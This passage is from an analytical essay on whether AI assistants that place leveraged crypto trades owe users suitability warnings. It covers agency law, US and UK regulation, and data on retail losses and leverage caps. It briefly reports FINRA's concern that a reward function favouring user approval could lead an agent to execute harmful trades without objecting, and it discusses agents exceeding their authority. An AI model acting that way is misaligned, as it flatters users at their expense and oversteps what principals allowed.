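One reason for the duty is that a broker usually understands leveraged products better than the customer does. A capable assistant often will too, and it can calculate the price at which liquidation would start and explain it briefly. But it can also be wrong. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists as a risk that general-purpose AI agents may lack the knowledge for complex, industry-specific tasks. Expertise alone also cannot explain why the duty depends on a recommendation, because the gap in knowledge between broker and customer is just as wide when the broker fills an order without recommending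 anything.

A recommendation adds reliance on the broker's judgement, and people do rely on assistants in this way. In the consumer research for the Mills review, around 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and there was limited awareness that formal routes to compensation would not apply. That figure concerns advice, though, and the renter has not asked for any. Someone who has discussed their budget with an assistant for months may still rely on it in a weaker way, by taking its silence about a trade as a sign that nothing is wrong, which nobody would do with an order form. How common this is among people who trade through assistants is an open question.

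Of the reasons for imposing suitability duties on brokers, conflicts of interest apply least to AI assistants, at least for now. A broker whose fee is a percentage of exposure earns more when the customer uses leverage, while a developer that charges a flat monthly subscription earns the same either way. An outside assistant may therefore judge the trade more impartially than the broker.

That could change. Mills warns that referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing could develop around general-purpose assistants before regulators adapt. Any broker that runs its own assistant already has a conflict of interest, because it designs the agent's behaviour and also earns from the trading.

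FINRA also identifies a source of bias that involves no payment. A badly designed reward function, the scoring rule developers use to train a model, could lead an agent to favour decisions that hurt investors. For instance, an assistant trained to please its users might place the renter's trade without objecting, because objecting would earn a lower rating.

When a customer places an exact order through an outside assistant, then, the assistant has expertise, but the customer relies on it little and its conflict of interest is small. That is a weak basis for a full suitability duty, which involves questions about age, tax status and other investments. Unlike most order-takers, however, the assistant knows about the customer's life. Expertise, reliance and conflict of interest don't quite cover the case where the assistant has just read that the money is for rent.

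### What an agent owes when told to trade

Under the common law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, whether or not the agent gives advice. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, Greg Ruppert contrasts human agents with AI agents, which "lack tacit knowledge" and may be less transparent and predictable than supervisors of human staff assume. Agency law does not bind the assistant, but it offers a worked-out standard for a person in roughly the same position.

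Four sections of the Restatement matter most here. Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within the authority the principal gave and follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.08 requires the agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, and an agent who claims special skill must meet the standard of people who have it. Section 8.10 requires the agent to act reasonably and avoid conduct likely to damage the principal's enterprise. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, when the principal would want them or when they are material to the agent's task.

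These duties suggest that the agent should inform the renter of the main risk without judging whether the trade is suitable. The order is lawful, so the agent should normally carry it out. But the renter may not know that the exchange would start closing the position after a fall of around 2%, and on the earlier assumptions a fall of that size is more likely than not within a week. This fact is material and takes one line to state, and most people about to stake their rent would want to know it. The agent should therefore tell the renter, then place the trade if the renter still wants it. An agent who finds the task too objectionable can decline to continue, but nothing in the four sections obliges the agent to stop the renter.

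An assistant can harm the hedger by doing too much. The hedger already knows the facts, so diligence mostly means executing the order quickly. If bitcoin rises 5% while the assistant is asking about savings and dependents, the hedger misses the $5,000 gain that the order was meant to bring.

The fourth user has given two lawful instructions that conflict. Under agency law, a principal can generally withdraw or change an instruction at any time, so the new order would prevail if the user meant it to replace the old one. But an agent must interpret instructions in light of what it knows the principal wants, and this user foresaw this situation a month ago. A human agent would be safest mentioning the earlier instruction and asking whether it still stands. Agency law offers little help with the harder problem of whether to trust the answer of someone who has just lost money.

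A defender of the tool argument can reply that courts have read the duty to inform more narrowly when the agent is a broker. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns* (2002), a customer who had lost hundreds of millions of dollars on leveraged currency futures argued that the broker should have given more warning. A federal appeals court threw out the jury's award, holding that a broker who does not control the account ordinarily has no continuing duty to monitor it or to volunteer advice and warnings. The customer was rich and experienced, and the court left room for stricter duties towards customers who clearly cannot protect themselves. Still, the decision makes it doubtful that a US court would hold a human broker liable for saying nothing to the renter. The case for a short warning rests on what a decent agent would do and how little effort it would take an assistant to give one.

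### US law: disclaimers, a staff statement and an unanswered letter

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood describes the assistant as a third-party agent the customer chose to connect, and does not guarantee the suitability of the assistant's output. Such disclosures may decide who bears a loss, but they cannot change whether something is a recommendation. A broker cannot disclaim FINRA's suitability rule where it applies, and under agency law the parties' label for their relationship does not determine what that relationship is.

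Two Coinbase products show how much a user's legal protection currently depends on how an assistant is labelled. According to Finder, Coinbase has registered Coinbase Advisor with the SEC as an investment adviser and with the NFA as a commodity trading adviser. Coinbase Advisor owes its users a fiduciary duty and needs their approval before it acts. Coinbase for Agents, which connects outside assistants, has a notice saying its outputs are "not investment advice". A customer could ask both products the same question about bitcoin and get much the same reply, but only Coinbase Advisor would owe that customer a fiduciary duty.

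It is unclear whether the developer of an outside assistant should also have to register. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. It excludes genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. An assistant's answer to one user's question is hardly impersonal, but a developer could respond that it sells a general-purpose service and is not in the business of advising on securities. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged in February 2026 that it was unresolved whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). By October the division's director was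 telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

The clearest official attempt to separate a tool from a broker concerns crypto software. The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (April 2026) sets out when a company can offer an interface for trading crypto securities without registering as a broker. The user must trade from a self-custodial wallet, so the provider has no access to the key that controls the money. The interface may turn the user's choices (buy or sell, which asset, how much, at what price) into a command for the user to sign.

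The provider loses this protection if it solicits specific trades, gives recommendations or advice, arranges financing, holds users' money, executes trades, or takes or routes orders. *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that SEC staff seem to distinguish routing an order from converting a user's parameters into a command.

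The statement also limits how the provider can earn money. The provider may charge the user a fixed fee, which can be a percentage of each trade, but the fee must not vary with the product or trading venue. Nobody else may pay the provider based on whether trades occur or on their size or value. This rules out payment for order flow, in which trading firms pay to receive customers' orders. WilmerHale calls allowing per-trade fees a notable departure, because SEC staff had historically treated such fees as a reason to require registration.

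None of this directly covers the example order, because bitcoin futures are not securities and Coinbase and Robinhood hold their customers' money. As an analogy, though, the statement fits the scale of requests closely. Executing an exact order resembles converting a user's own parameters. Default settings are allowed if the user can change them and the provider discloses how it chose them, so a published default of 2x might be allowed if leverage did not count as arranging financing. A number that the model picks after reading the conversation would not be allowed, because the interface may not exercise discretion over the trade. Recommending a position or running a standing mandate is clearly not allowed.

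One condition is that software preparing the trade must follow objective parameters that the provider has disclosed in advance and that others can verify. A language model would have trouble meeting this condition even with an exact order, because it interprets free text instead of following such parameters.

The SEC staff's views have no legal force and lapse after five years unless the Commission acts. Commissioner Hester Peirce welcomed them but would prefer a full review of the broker definition through formal rulemaking, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Covered User Interfaces* (2026). The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2026), asked for the same process in June.

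No comparable statement covers agentic trading in ordinary brokerage accounts. On June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about it in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026). They asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest, and whether agents or the people controlling them will have to act in the user's best interest. The members urged the SEC to return to the issues in a proposal it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025, which addressed conflicts of interest in predictive analytics.

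Members of the minority party sent the SEC a letter asking for answers by July 31. The SEC had published none by August 13, according to the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). It appears not to have replied publicly since. The silence may mean little, because the agency can ignore a letter from minority-party members or answer it privately.

Atkins had already said in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". That principle settles the case of a broker that builds its own agent. It is much less helpful when the broker supplies the account, a developer supplies the model and the customer connects them, because, as elmerdata.ai points out, it is unclear which of them deployed the tool.

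FINRA leaves the same gap because its oversight report covers only AI that member firms use in their own business. In the report, FINRA advises brokers to consider tracking what AI agents do, restricting their actions and deciding where a human should approve them. It also warns that agents may exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", which is close to the language of agency law. FINRA's rules bind its members, and connecting ChatGPT to a brokerage account does not by itself make OpenAI or the customer a member.

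### The Mills review and the UK's regulatory perimeter

In the UK, a company needs FCA authorisation to carry on certain financial activities by way of business. The Treasury sets the boundary around those activities, known as the regulatory perimeter. The perimeter generally includes personal recommendations based on someone's circumstances but not general guidance.

Mills considers the activity-based approach broadly sound but finds that general-purpose assistants are putting it under pressure. An assistant can tailor its answer to everything a user has told it without its developer clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Authorised firms complained to the review that the rules keep them from offering similarly personal help. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional regulated advice, so new duties that made assistants as cautious as authorised firms could take useful help away from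 people who have no other source of it.

The review's first recommendation is that the FCA investigate, within three to six months of July 2026, how consumers use general-purpose models for their finances. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. The review also mentions the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under regulation without making the company seek full authorisation. Placing leveraged trades through an assistant is a narrow activity and looks like a plausible candidate, though the review does not give this example.

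Mills separately recommends that the FCA lead work on minimum conditions for AI agents that act for consumers. These would include mandates that other systems can verify and that state what the agent may do, up to what limits, and how the consumer can revoke its authority. The decision on all these proposals rests with the FCA.

### An unsuitable order and an execution error

Public debate about responsibility often starts with agents that make mistakes. In February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent a stranger on X everything it held, worth about $250,000 according to the bot, instead of a small crypto tip. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had set it up days earlier with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". The bot was not connected to a brokerage account.

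That was an execution error, because the bot didn't do what it was supposed to do. In the renter's case, the assistant opens a 20x long position on bitcoin with $5,000, as the renter asked, and the harm comes from the order itself.

The two problems need different safeguards. A cap on the size of each transaction would have limited the damage from Lobstar Wilde's mistake, but the renter's order may be within any cap the renter has set. Robinhood has promised to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which would expose an error but wouldn't flag the renter's order, because the agent did exactly what the renter asked. The insurance fund for US brokerage customers doesn't help with either problem, since it covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not bad trades or bad advice.

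However, the distinction depends on a clear instruction. If a user asks only for "a leveraged position", expecting 2x, and gets 20x, the user will call it a mistake, but the developer can call it a reasonable reading of a vague request. Without an exact order to compare the trade with, a reviewer checking for errors has to ask what a careful agent would have chosen for this user, which is a judgement about suitability.

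### Broker, developer, deploying firm or user

If someone should make that judgement, it matters who does. Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, often suggest placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the example order, that depends on who knows the customer and who can stop the trade. Who profits from the trade also matters, because it affects how much anyone can trust the judgement. The deploying firm in the table is the company whose app or service runs the assistant. It may be the developer, the broker or a separate business.

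| Party | Knowledge of the customer | Power to stop the order | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker or exchange | Account-opening answers, and positions and trades at that firm; usually not the chat | Can reject any order on its own server | Often fees that rise with trading and exposure |
| Model developer | Shapes how the model uses what it reads, but staff don't normally follow the chat | Can train the model to ask, warn or refuse; cannot stop orders placed another way | Mostly subscriptions or usage fees |
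| Deploying firm | The chat, and any accounts the user connects | Can add a check before the order leaves the app | Varies; trading fees if the firm is the broker |
| User | Their own circumstances, though perhaps not how the product works | Can withhold the order or the approval | Gains or loses on the trade |

The broker is the obvious party to bear a suitability duty in law, because it can lose its licence, regulators already supervise it, and its server is the last point at which anyone can stop the trade. If the broker also runs the assistant, it has the user's conversation with the assistant and can hardly claim that it merely received an order. The case for a duty is strongest in this situation, especially because the broker profits from the trading.

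When the customer connects an outside assistant, the broker can stop the order but doesn't know about the rent. The assistant has that information but no licence, and its developer has to write one policy for users in dozens of countries with different rules. Sending the whole conversation to the broker would supply the missing information, but it would also reveal the renter's private affairs to a company that earns money from the renter's trades.

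A mandate of the kind Mills proposes would reveal far less. The fourth user could have told the assistant a month ago to register a limit with the broker, such as no new leveraged positions in any week with a loss. The broker could then enforce the limit from its own records without seeing the chat, and the user could not undo it by persuading the assistant. This works only for users who set limits in advance, so it would not help the renter.

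The brokers' terms now more or less leave the duty with the user. That suits the hedger, who knows more about the trade than anyone else involved, but it is much less suitable for the first user if that user has misunderstood what 20x means and so can't guard against the risk.

The relevant fact about the renter appears only in the conversation, which suggests that the duty should fall on whoever runs the assistant. But a legal duty that began only when the assistant knew something relevant could backfire. Developers would have a reason to build assistants that forget what users tell them about money or avoid the subject, just as cautious brokers keep their conversations general. A duty to ask every user about their finances would remove that incentive, but it would put the hedger through an interview before every trade.

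## What retail users lose and what leverage adds

Checking leveraged trades is worthwhile only if they do real harm. Arguments that they do often fail to distinguish three claims: that most retail users of leveraged products lose money, that leverage causes part of the loss, and that a particular user will be harmed. Regulators' data establish the first claim beyond serious dispute. Studies of leverage caps indicate that leverage adds to the losses, but their estimates differ enormously. Averages cannot establish whether the renter or the first user will be harmed.

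### How many users lose money

ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) contains some of the most detailed recent figures on CFDs. The Australian regulator collected client results for the year to June 2024 from the firms that sell CFDs. The averages in the last column are the totals for retail clients divided by the number of clients.

| Result for the year, after fees | Retail clients | Total | Average per client |
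|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money | 133,674 (68%) | −A$458.0 million | −A$3,426 |
| Made money | 57,183 (29%) | +A$172.3 million | +A$3,014 |
| Broke even | 4,529 (2%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 195,386 | −A$285.7 million | −A$1,462 |

Fees came to about A$100 million, or 35% of the net loss. They also turned a profit into a loss for 5% of clients. Clients who traded more were more likely to lose money. After fees, 64% of the least active group lost money, compared with 76% of those who averaged more than 50 open positions a month.

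Most Australian CFD clients lost money, and the average loser lost more than the average winner gained, so clients also lost money on average. The average matters because a loss rate alone can mislead. In a fair lottery with one prize, nearly everyone loses, but the average result is zero.

Results also depended on the product. About 60% of clients lost money on share-index CFDs, 69% on crypto CFDs and 85% on options CFDs, which combine the leverage of a CFD with that of an option. ASIC writes of options CFDs, "It's not clear to us who this product is appropriate for."

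The crypto figure, which covers 61,424 clients, is the closest match to the example order. Australia caps retail leverage on crypto CFDs at 2x, so most of these clients lost money with at most a tenth of the leverage in the example. Large crypto exchanges rarely publish comparable results for perpetual futures, so the loss rate at 20x is uncertain.

Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, analysed the accounts of 7.86 million individuals for SEBI, India's market regulator. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of them lost money after costs, and the average result was a loss of about ₹117,000. Even before costs, 82.1% had lost money, so costs were not the main reason most of them lost.

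Options traders in India lost more often than futures traders (87.7% against 66%), but the average loss over the two years to March 2026 was larger in futures (₹197,000 against ₹153,000) because futures traders typically took bigger positions. Before costs, one trader's loss on a derivative is another's gain. Firms trading with their own money made about ₹445 billion in the latest year, while individuals lost about ₹722 billion.

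Practice doesn't seem to help much. Patankar and Rath found that about 88% of people lost money, whether they were new to derivatives or had traded them in earlier years. They also cite a study by Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2020) of Brazilians who took up day trading in share-index futures. Of those who kept going for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, even though losing traders often give up and those who persist might be expected to be better. Only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage.

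In the US, about two in three retail currency accounts also lose money in a typical quarter, according to official figures that Patankar and Rath cite. Options matter more for Robinhood's agents, which can already buy them. *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers* (Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya, 2023) found that US retail investors lose money on options on average. These investors favour cheap weekly contracts, on which the gap between the buying and selling price averages 12.6%.

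### Separating leverage from the people who choose it

None of these figures shows that leverage caused the losses, because people choose how much leverage to use. Those who choose a lot may be overconfident, fond of gambling, or short of money and in a hurry, and they might do badly at any leverage. If so, comparing them with cautious traders would introduce selection bias, because losses caused by these traits or circumstances would be attributed to leverage.

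Losses can also raise a client's measured leverage, rather than result from it. Peshev (2021), in *Analysing CFD Retail Investors' Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment*, found that clients of EU firms who used more margin relative to the money in their accounts had worse returns. But a client who loses money has less in the account, which raises that ratio even if the client's positions stay the same.

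A rule that limits leverage for some traders but not for similar ones avoids most of these problems. In October 2010, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission capped retail leverage at 50x on major currency pairs and 20x on others. European regulators imposed no such cap at the time, and many of the same brokers served both markets.

Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, compared 1,193 American traders with 1,479 Europeans in the months before and after the US leverage cap took effect. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the Europeans' results from the change in the Americans' results. This removes fixed differences between the groups and market movements that affect both. The remaining difference is the effect of the cap, provided that the two groups' results would otherwise have moved in parallel.

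Before the cap, the fifth of American traders who used the most leverage lost 44% a month on average, and the fifth who used the least lost 3%. After the cap, the gap between them narrowed by 23 percentage points, from 41 to 18. Among European traders, who had no cap, the same gap narrowed by about 6 points. From the difference, Heimer and Simsek estimate that the cap reduced the most leveraged traders' monthly loss by 18 points after rounding, or about 40%.

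A simple comparison would have given an estimate of 41 points for the effect of leverage, while the better design gives 18 points for the effect of the cap. Some of the other 23 points presumably reflect selection, and some may still reflect leverage, because Americans could still trade at 50x.

The parallel-trends assumption held up fairly well. The two groups' trading had moved together before October. When the Commission proposed a much tighter cap of 10x in January 2010, online searches for "forex leverage" spiked, but neither trading nor returns changed significantly until the actual cap took effect. The sample is a weaker point because it came from a social network for traders, though Heimer and Simsek found a similar link between leverage and poor returns in records from a large broker.

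The volatility of a position is the volatility of the asset multiplied by the leverage, so a 20x bitcoin trade can be more volatile than a 50x currency trade. If a major currency pair has a daily volatility of 0.6%, a 50x position in it, the largest the American cap allowed, has a daily volatility of 30%. With the 3% assumed earlier for bitcoin, the 20x example order has a daily volatility of 60%, about twice as much.

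### Trading costs and reluctance to sell

Most of the improvement in the American data seems to come from lower trading costs. Currency brokers earn the gap between buying and selling prices, so traders pay more on larger positions. At 50x leverage, a gap of 0.03% costs a trader 1.5% of the money behind the position on every trade, and the traders in the sample made six or seven trades on the days they traded. The cap cut their trading volume by about 23%.

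Heimer and Simsek had no direct record of these costs, so they tried a range of plausible values. At a cost of 0.02% per trade, the most leveraged Americans, who lost 44% a month before the cap, would have lost 17% without trading costs. If costs were somewhat higher, the most and least leveraged traders did about equally well before paying them. On that reading, heavily leveraged traders were no worse than others at predicting currency movements, but they paid far more for each trade.

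Heimer and Imas (2022) found in *Biased by Choice* that limits on leverage also improve decisions. Many investors sell their winners quickly and hold on to their losers, which is called the disposition effect. A trader who can borrow freely can keep a losing position and still open new ones. Limiting leverage gives the trader a reason to close the losing position, because it ties up money they want to use elsewhere. Traders under a cap timed their trades better and showed less of the disposition effect, and the result also appeared in two experimental settings.

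Heimer and Imas argue in *Doing Less with More*, an earlier version of the paper, that extra leverage can make investors worse off when they use it to put off the pain of admitting a loss. In standard theory it cannot, because nobody has to use it. Dai, Qin and Wang (2023), in *Dynamic Trading with Realization Utility*, modelled an investor who feels a gain or a loss when selling. In their model, leverage makes the investor more reluctant to sell at a loss, and a limit on leverage weakens that reluctance.

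The two explanations are somewhat hard to reconcile. Better timing should raise returns before costs, but Heimer and Simsek estimated that those returns hardly changed. Their estimate depends on assumed costs, though, so both effects could be real.

Overconfidence may also matter. An earlier working paper on the American cap, *Give 'em Enough Rope*, offers it as an explanation for why people want leverage and why they do badly with it. The paper also gives a larger estimate of the cap's benefit, a reduction of up to three-quarters in the loss per trade.

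### What the European and Australian caps did

Europe's leverage caps took effect on August 1, 2018. They ranged from 30x on major currency pairs to 5x on individual shares and 2x on crypto, and national regulators made similar limits permanent in 2019.

Eliner (2022), in *Essays on the Behavior and Performance of Retail Investors*, used the records of a global broker whose European customers faced the caps while its other customers did not. The caps improved European customers' returns by 5.2 basis points (0.052 percentage points) a month, or $2.60 on $5,000. On the same $5,000, the 18-percentage-point improvement among the most leveraged American currency traders would be $900.

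That comparison is a little unfair because the American figure covers only the heaviest users of leverage. But the average improvement across all the American groups was still about 5 points, roughly a hundred times Eliner's figure. Currency traders in 2010 could use extreme leverage and lost money unusually fast, which may explain part of the difference. Eliner calls leverage "highly detrimental" to retail traders' wealth, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of a few dollars a month.

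Eliner also compared trades by the same customer in the same asset on the same day. Trades at 2x returned 1.9 basis points less than trades without leverage, and trades at 400x returned 7.6 basis points less. This comparison controls for differences in skill between customers, though a customer might still use more leverage on the trades that turn out worst.

Some of the broker's customers had used leverage despite signs that they didn't understand it: they had failed a one-question quiz about it or reported too little experience for it. The caps helped these customers more than the others, which bears directly on the first user.

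Traders can get around a leverage cap by choosing riskier assets. Pelster (2022) found in *The leverage substitution* that customers subject to the European caps used less leverage and earned better returns, but moved into shares that were about 7% more volatile and traded crypto more often. For most people, this undid little of the reduction in risk. Someone who went from 10x to 5x leverage and chose shares 7% more volatile would still have cut the position's volatility by about 46%. But the heaviest users of leverage switched the most, and their returns did not improve.

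Other traders may have left altogether. Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped* reported criticism that the European limits had done little except push business offshore. That criticism goes too far, because later work by Eliner and Pelster shows real effects among customers who stayed. But Pelster deliberately studied people who traded with the same broker before and after the change. He mentions forum posts by traders looking for brokers abroad, but his study cannot show how many of those who left found one or what they lost there.

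In Australia, the number of retail clients trading CFDs in an average quarter fell from about 512,000 in the year before the March 2021 leverage cap to about 110,000 in the year to June 2024. ASIC doesn't attribute the whole decline to the cap. Firms also lost many foreign clients, and clients drop out quickly anyway. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it can't show how much the cap reduced losses.

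Australian clients can also avoid the cap if a firm classifies them as wholesale, a status meant for wealthy or experienced investors. Active wholesale clients rose from 2,624 in the last quarter of 2020 to 7,938 in the next quarter, when the cap was about to start, and averaged 9,524 in the year to June 2024. That increase is tiny compared with the fall in retail clients, but the wholesale clients who lost money that year lost A$738 million in total, more than all the losing retail clients combined. Their average loss was about A$88,000.

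Wholesale clients were richer and traded on a larger scale, so leverage alone doesn't explain the difference in losses. But a retail client misclassified as wholesale could still lose far more than the average retail client. ASIC has begun reviewing how firms decide who counts as wholesale.

An assistant that refused to place a 20x trade would be a much weaker barrier than any of these caps, because the user could place the order in the broker's app. If people respond as Pelster's traders did, a refusal would give the least protection to the users most determined to take the risk. It could give more to someone who hadn't understood the trade and had no strong wish to make it.

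### Why too much leverage shrinks money over time

The studies of leverage caps measure average returns. Leverage also does damage that an average hides.

Suppose an asset rises 2% one day and falls 2% the next. An investor without leverage ends with 1.02 × 0.98 = 99.96% of the starting money. Now suppose the investor uses 20x leverage and resets the position after the first day to 20 times the remaining money. The investor gains 40% and then loses 40%, which leaves 1.4 × 0.6 = 84%. The loss is 16% instead of 0.04%, which is 400 times (20 squared) as large.

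The general formula for someone who keeps leverage constant in this way is

g ≈ Lm − L²s²/2

where g is the yearly growth rate of the investor's money above the interest rate, L is the leverage, m is the asset's average yearly return above the interest rate, and s is its yearly volatility. The gain from the asset's return rises in proportion to leverage, but the loss from volatility rises with its square. Growth therefore peaks at L = m/s² and turns negative above twice that level.

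If m = 6% and s = 16%, which are reasonable figures for a broad share index, growth peaks at 0.06/0.0256, or about 2.3x leverage, and turns negative above about 4.7x. The table shows what $5,000 becomes after a year with a zero interest rate and no costs.

| Leverage | Growth rate | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 4.7% | $5,242 | $5,309 |
| 2x | 6.9% | $5,356 | $5,637 |
| 5x | −2.0% | $4,901 | $6,749 |
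| 10x | −68% | $2,533 | $9,111 |
| 20x | −392% | $99 | $16,601 |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, so −392% means the money shrinks to about 2% of its starting value. The median is the result that half of investors would beat. At 20x, the average result is more than three times the starting money, but only because a few investors make enormous gains. Half of all investors end the year with less than $100.

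Bitcoin is far more volatile than a share index. A daily volatility of 3% comes to about 57% a year. Even if bitcoin returned 30% a year more than cash on average, growth would peak at about 0.9x leverage and turn negative above 1.8x. To break even at a constant 20x, a trader would need an average return of almost 330% a year.

Costs lower the limits further. If fees and funding took 3% of exposure a year in the share-index example, they would halve m, and growth would peak at 1.2x leverage and turn negative above 2.3x. On perpetual futures, holders of long positions often pay holders of short ones, though the payments sometimes go the other way. At a rate of 0.01% every eight hours, the example position would cost $30 a day, or 0.6% of the $5,000.

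Forced liquidation leaves users worse off than the formula implies. An investor who keeps leverage constant sells after a fall and buys again after a rise. An exchange that closes part of a position as described earlier sells but does not buy back, so the user takes the loss and then holds a smaller position during any recovery.

The formula describes repeated bets with all of one's money, so it is a limited guide to a single order. The leverage that matters for a person's overall wealth is exposure divided by everything the person owns. If the first user has $1 million in savings, $100,000 of bitcoin exposure is a leverage of 0.1x. The hedger's order reduces exposure. A renter with no other savings is leveraged 20x, and will very probably end up with nothing if they keep betting that way.

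### Hedging, winning and enjoyment

Loss figures include some people who have not lost money overall. Suppose a trader holds a long bitcoin position at one exchange and hedges it with a short position at another. If bitcoin falls, a regulator's table would count the trader as having lost money because it would omit the larger gain on the short position.

Hedging cannot explain much of the Indian result, though. Patankar and Rath matched derivatives traders to their holdings and found that 35% owned no shares or share funds at the end of March 2026, and 78% owned less than ₹100,000 worth. In the year to March 2026, 59% of turnover in index options came from contracts on their last day before expiry, an unlikely choice for protecting a long-term portfolio. Traders who bought and sold more actual shares relative to their derivatives lost less often, according to Outlook Business. Some of them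 may have been hedging, but they may also have been richer or more careful.

In ASIC's data, 29% of retail clients made money over the year. One year is too short to show whether they were skilled or lucky, and few clients trade long enough to find out. Of those who started trading in the first quarter of that year, 67% had stopped by year-end.

Other users may lose money and think it well spent. The average Australian client's net loss works out at A$28 a week, about what many hobbies cost. Whether enjoyment can justify the loss is a question about autonomy, but a person who treats leveraged trading as a hobby also faces a small chance of losing far more than the average. In India, the 2.7% of losing traders who each lost more than ₹1 million accounted for 49% of all the money lost.

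### Whether automation helps

An assistant might improve these results if it trades with more discipline than a person. Of the 8,873 retail clients in ASIC's data who used algorithmic trading, 62% lost money, compared with 68% of all retail clients. With so many clients, the gap is unlikely to be chance. It more likely reflects selection, because people who can set up a trading program probably know more about markets than the average client. The 62% figure also doesn't show how much these clients lost.

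Of the clients who automatically copied other people's trades, 67% lost money. Managed accounts, in which someone else trades for the client, had the lowest loss rate at 53%, but only 121 people used them.

In India, foreign funds and firms trading their own money earned 99% of their gross profits through entities that used trading algorithms. Individuals whose accounts showed algorithmic orders lost money overall, but that result is hard to interpret because the group includes people whose brokers automatically closed their positions at the end of the day.

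None of these figures covers assistants built on language models. The example order would also be a poor test of such an assistant, because carrying out an exact order requires no judgement about the market. But the assistant does make trading easier. If Heimer and Simsek are right that trading costs cause much of the losses, an assistant that leads people to trade more often could increase their losses even if it never makes a mistake.

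### From the average to one user

For the first user, the assistant has almost nothing to go on except general loss rates. From these it can guess that the trade will lose money, but learning more about the user would probably not make that guess much more accurate. In Patankar and Rath's data, 89% of traders under 30 lost money, compared with 81% of those over 60. The rate was 88% for people with incomes below ₹500,000 a year and 81% for those above ₹10 million.

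The effect of a loss varies far more from person to person. About three-quarters of the Indian traders whose income was on record earned less than ₹500,000 a year, and they bore 53% of the losses among traders with recorded incomes. If their losses were otherwise typical, these lower earners lost an average of about ₹80,000 each, or more than 15% of a year's income. The wealthiest traders also lost money most of the time, but many of them could lose ₹80,000 without changing how they live.

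Whether losing money harms a user therefore depends on what the money was for. The chance that the example order fails depends on bitcoin's price and the exchange's margin rules, so it is the same for the renter as for a millionaire who places the same trade for fun. On the earlier assumptions, a fall large enough to wipe out the whole $5,000 is slightly more likely than not within a week. That loss would annoy the millionaire but leave the renter unable to pay the rent. An assistant can't predict whether bitcoin will rise or fall, but it can often find out what the user needs the money for.

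## User autonomy and paternalism

Suppose the assistant knows that the renter's $5,000 is for rent and that the position has about an even chance of losing all of it within a week. The renter can still say that it is their money and their decision. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight that answer deserves, and much of the modern debate starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

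### What autonomy and paternalism mean

Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin started from Mill's principle and defined paternalism, roughly, as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, interests or values. His later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a broader definition that includes omissions. On that definition, an assistant could be paternalistic by not placing an order, if it held back for the user's own good and without the user's consent.

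Autonomy means, roughly, running one's own life by one's own values. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg separated the ability to do this from the right to do it. In his view, an adult who makes foolish choices still has the right to make them, just as a badly governed country is still sovereign. Dworkin put more emphasis on ability in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), where he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. The difference matters for the fourth user, who has the right to trade but has also tried to control the desire to do it.

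Soft paternalism permits interference only where a choice may be uninformed or not truly voluntary, while hard paternalism also permits interference with an informed, voluntary choice. In Mill's example, a stranger may pull back someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. Once it is clear that the walker knows about the danger, a soft paternalist lets go, but a hard paternalist may keep holding on.

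Mill added that if harm is possible but not certain, the stranger should warn the walker but not stop him. A leveraged bitcoin trade carries this kind of risk, and an assistant nearly always has time to give a one-line warning before sending the order.

### The argument for placing the order

The renter's answer can be written out as an argument:

1. If the trade fails, the loss falls on the user.
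2. The user is a competent adult.
3. The trade is lawful.
4. Nobody should override a competent adult's lawful choice about their own affairs.
5. So the assistant should place the order.

Whether the third premise is true depends mostly on where the user lives. British rules, and probably EU ones, would stop a broker from selling this trade to a retail customer, but many other countries allow it.

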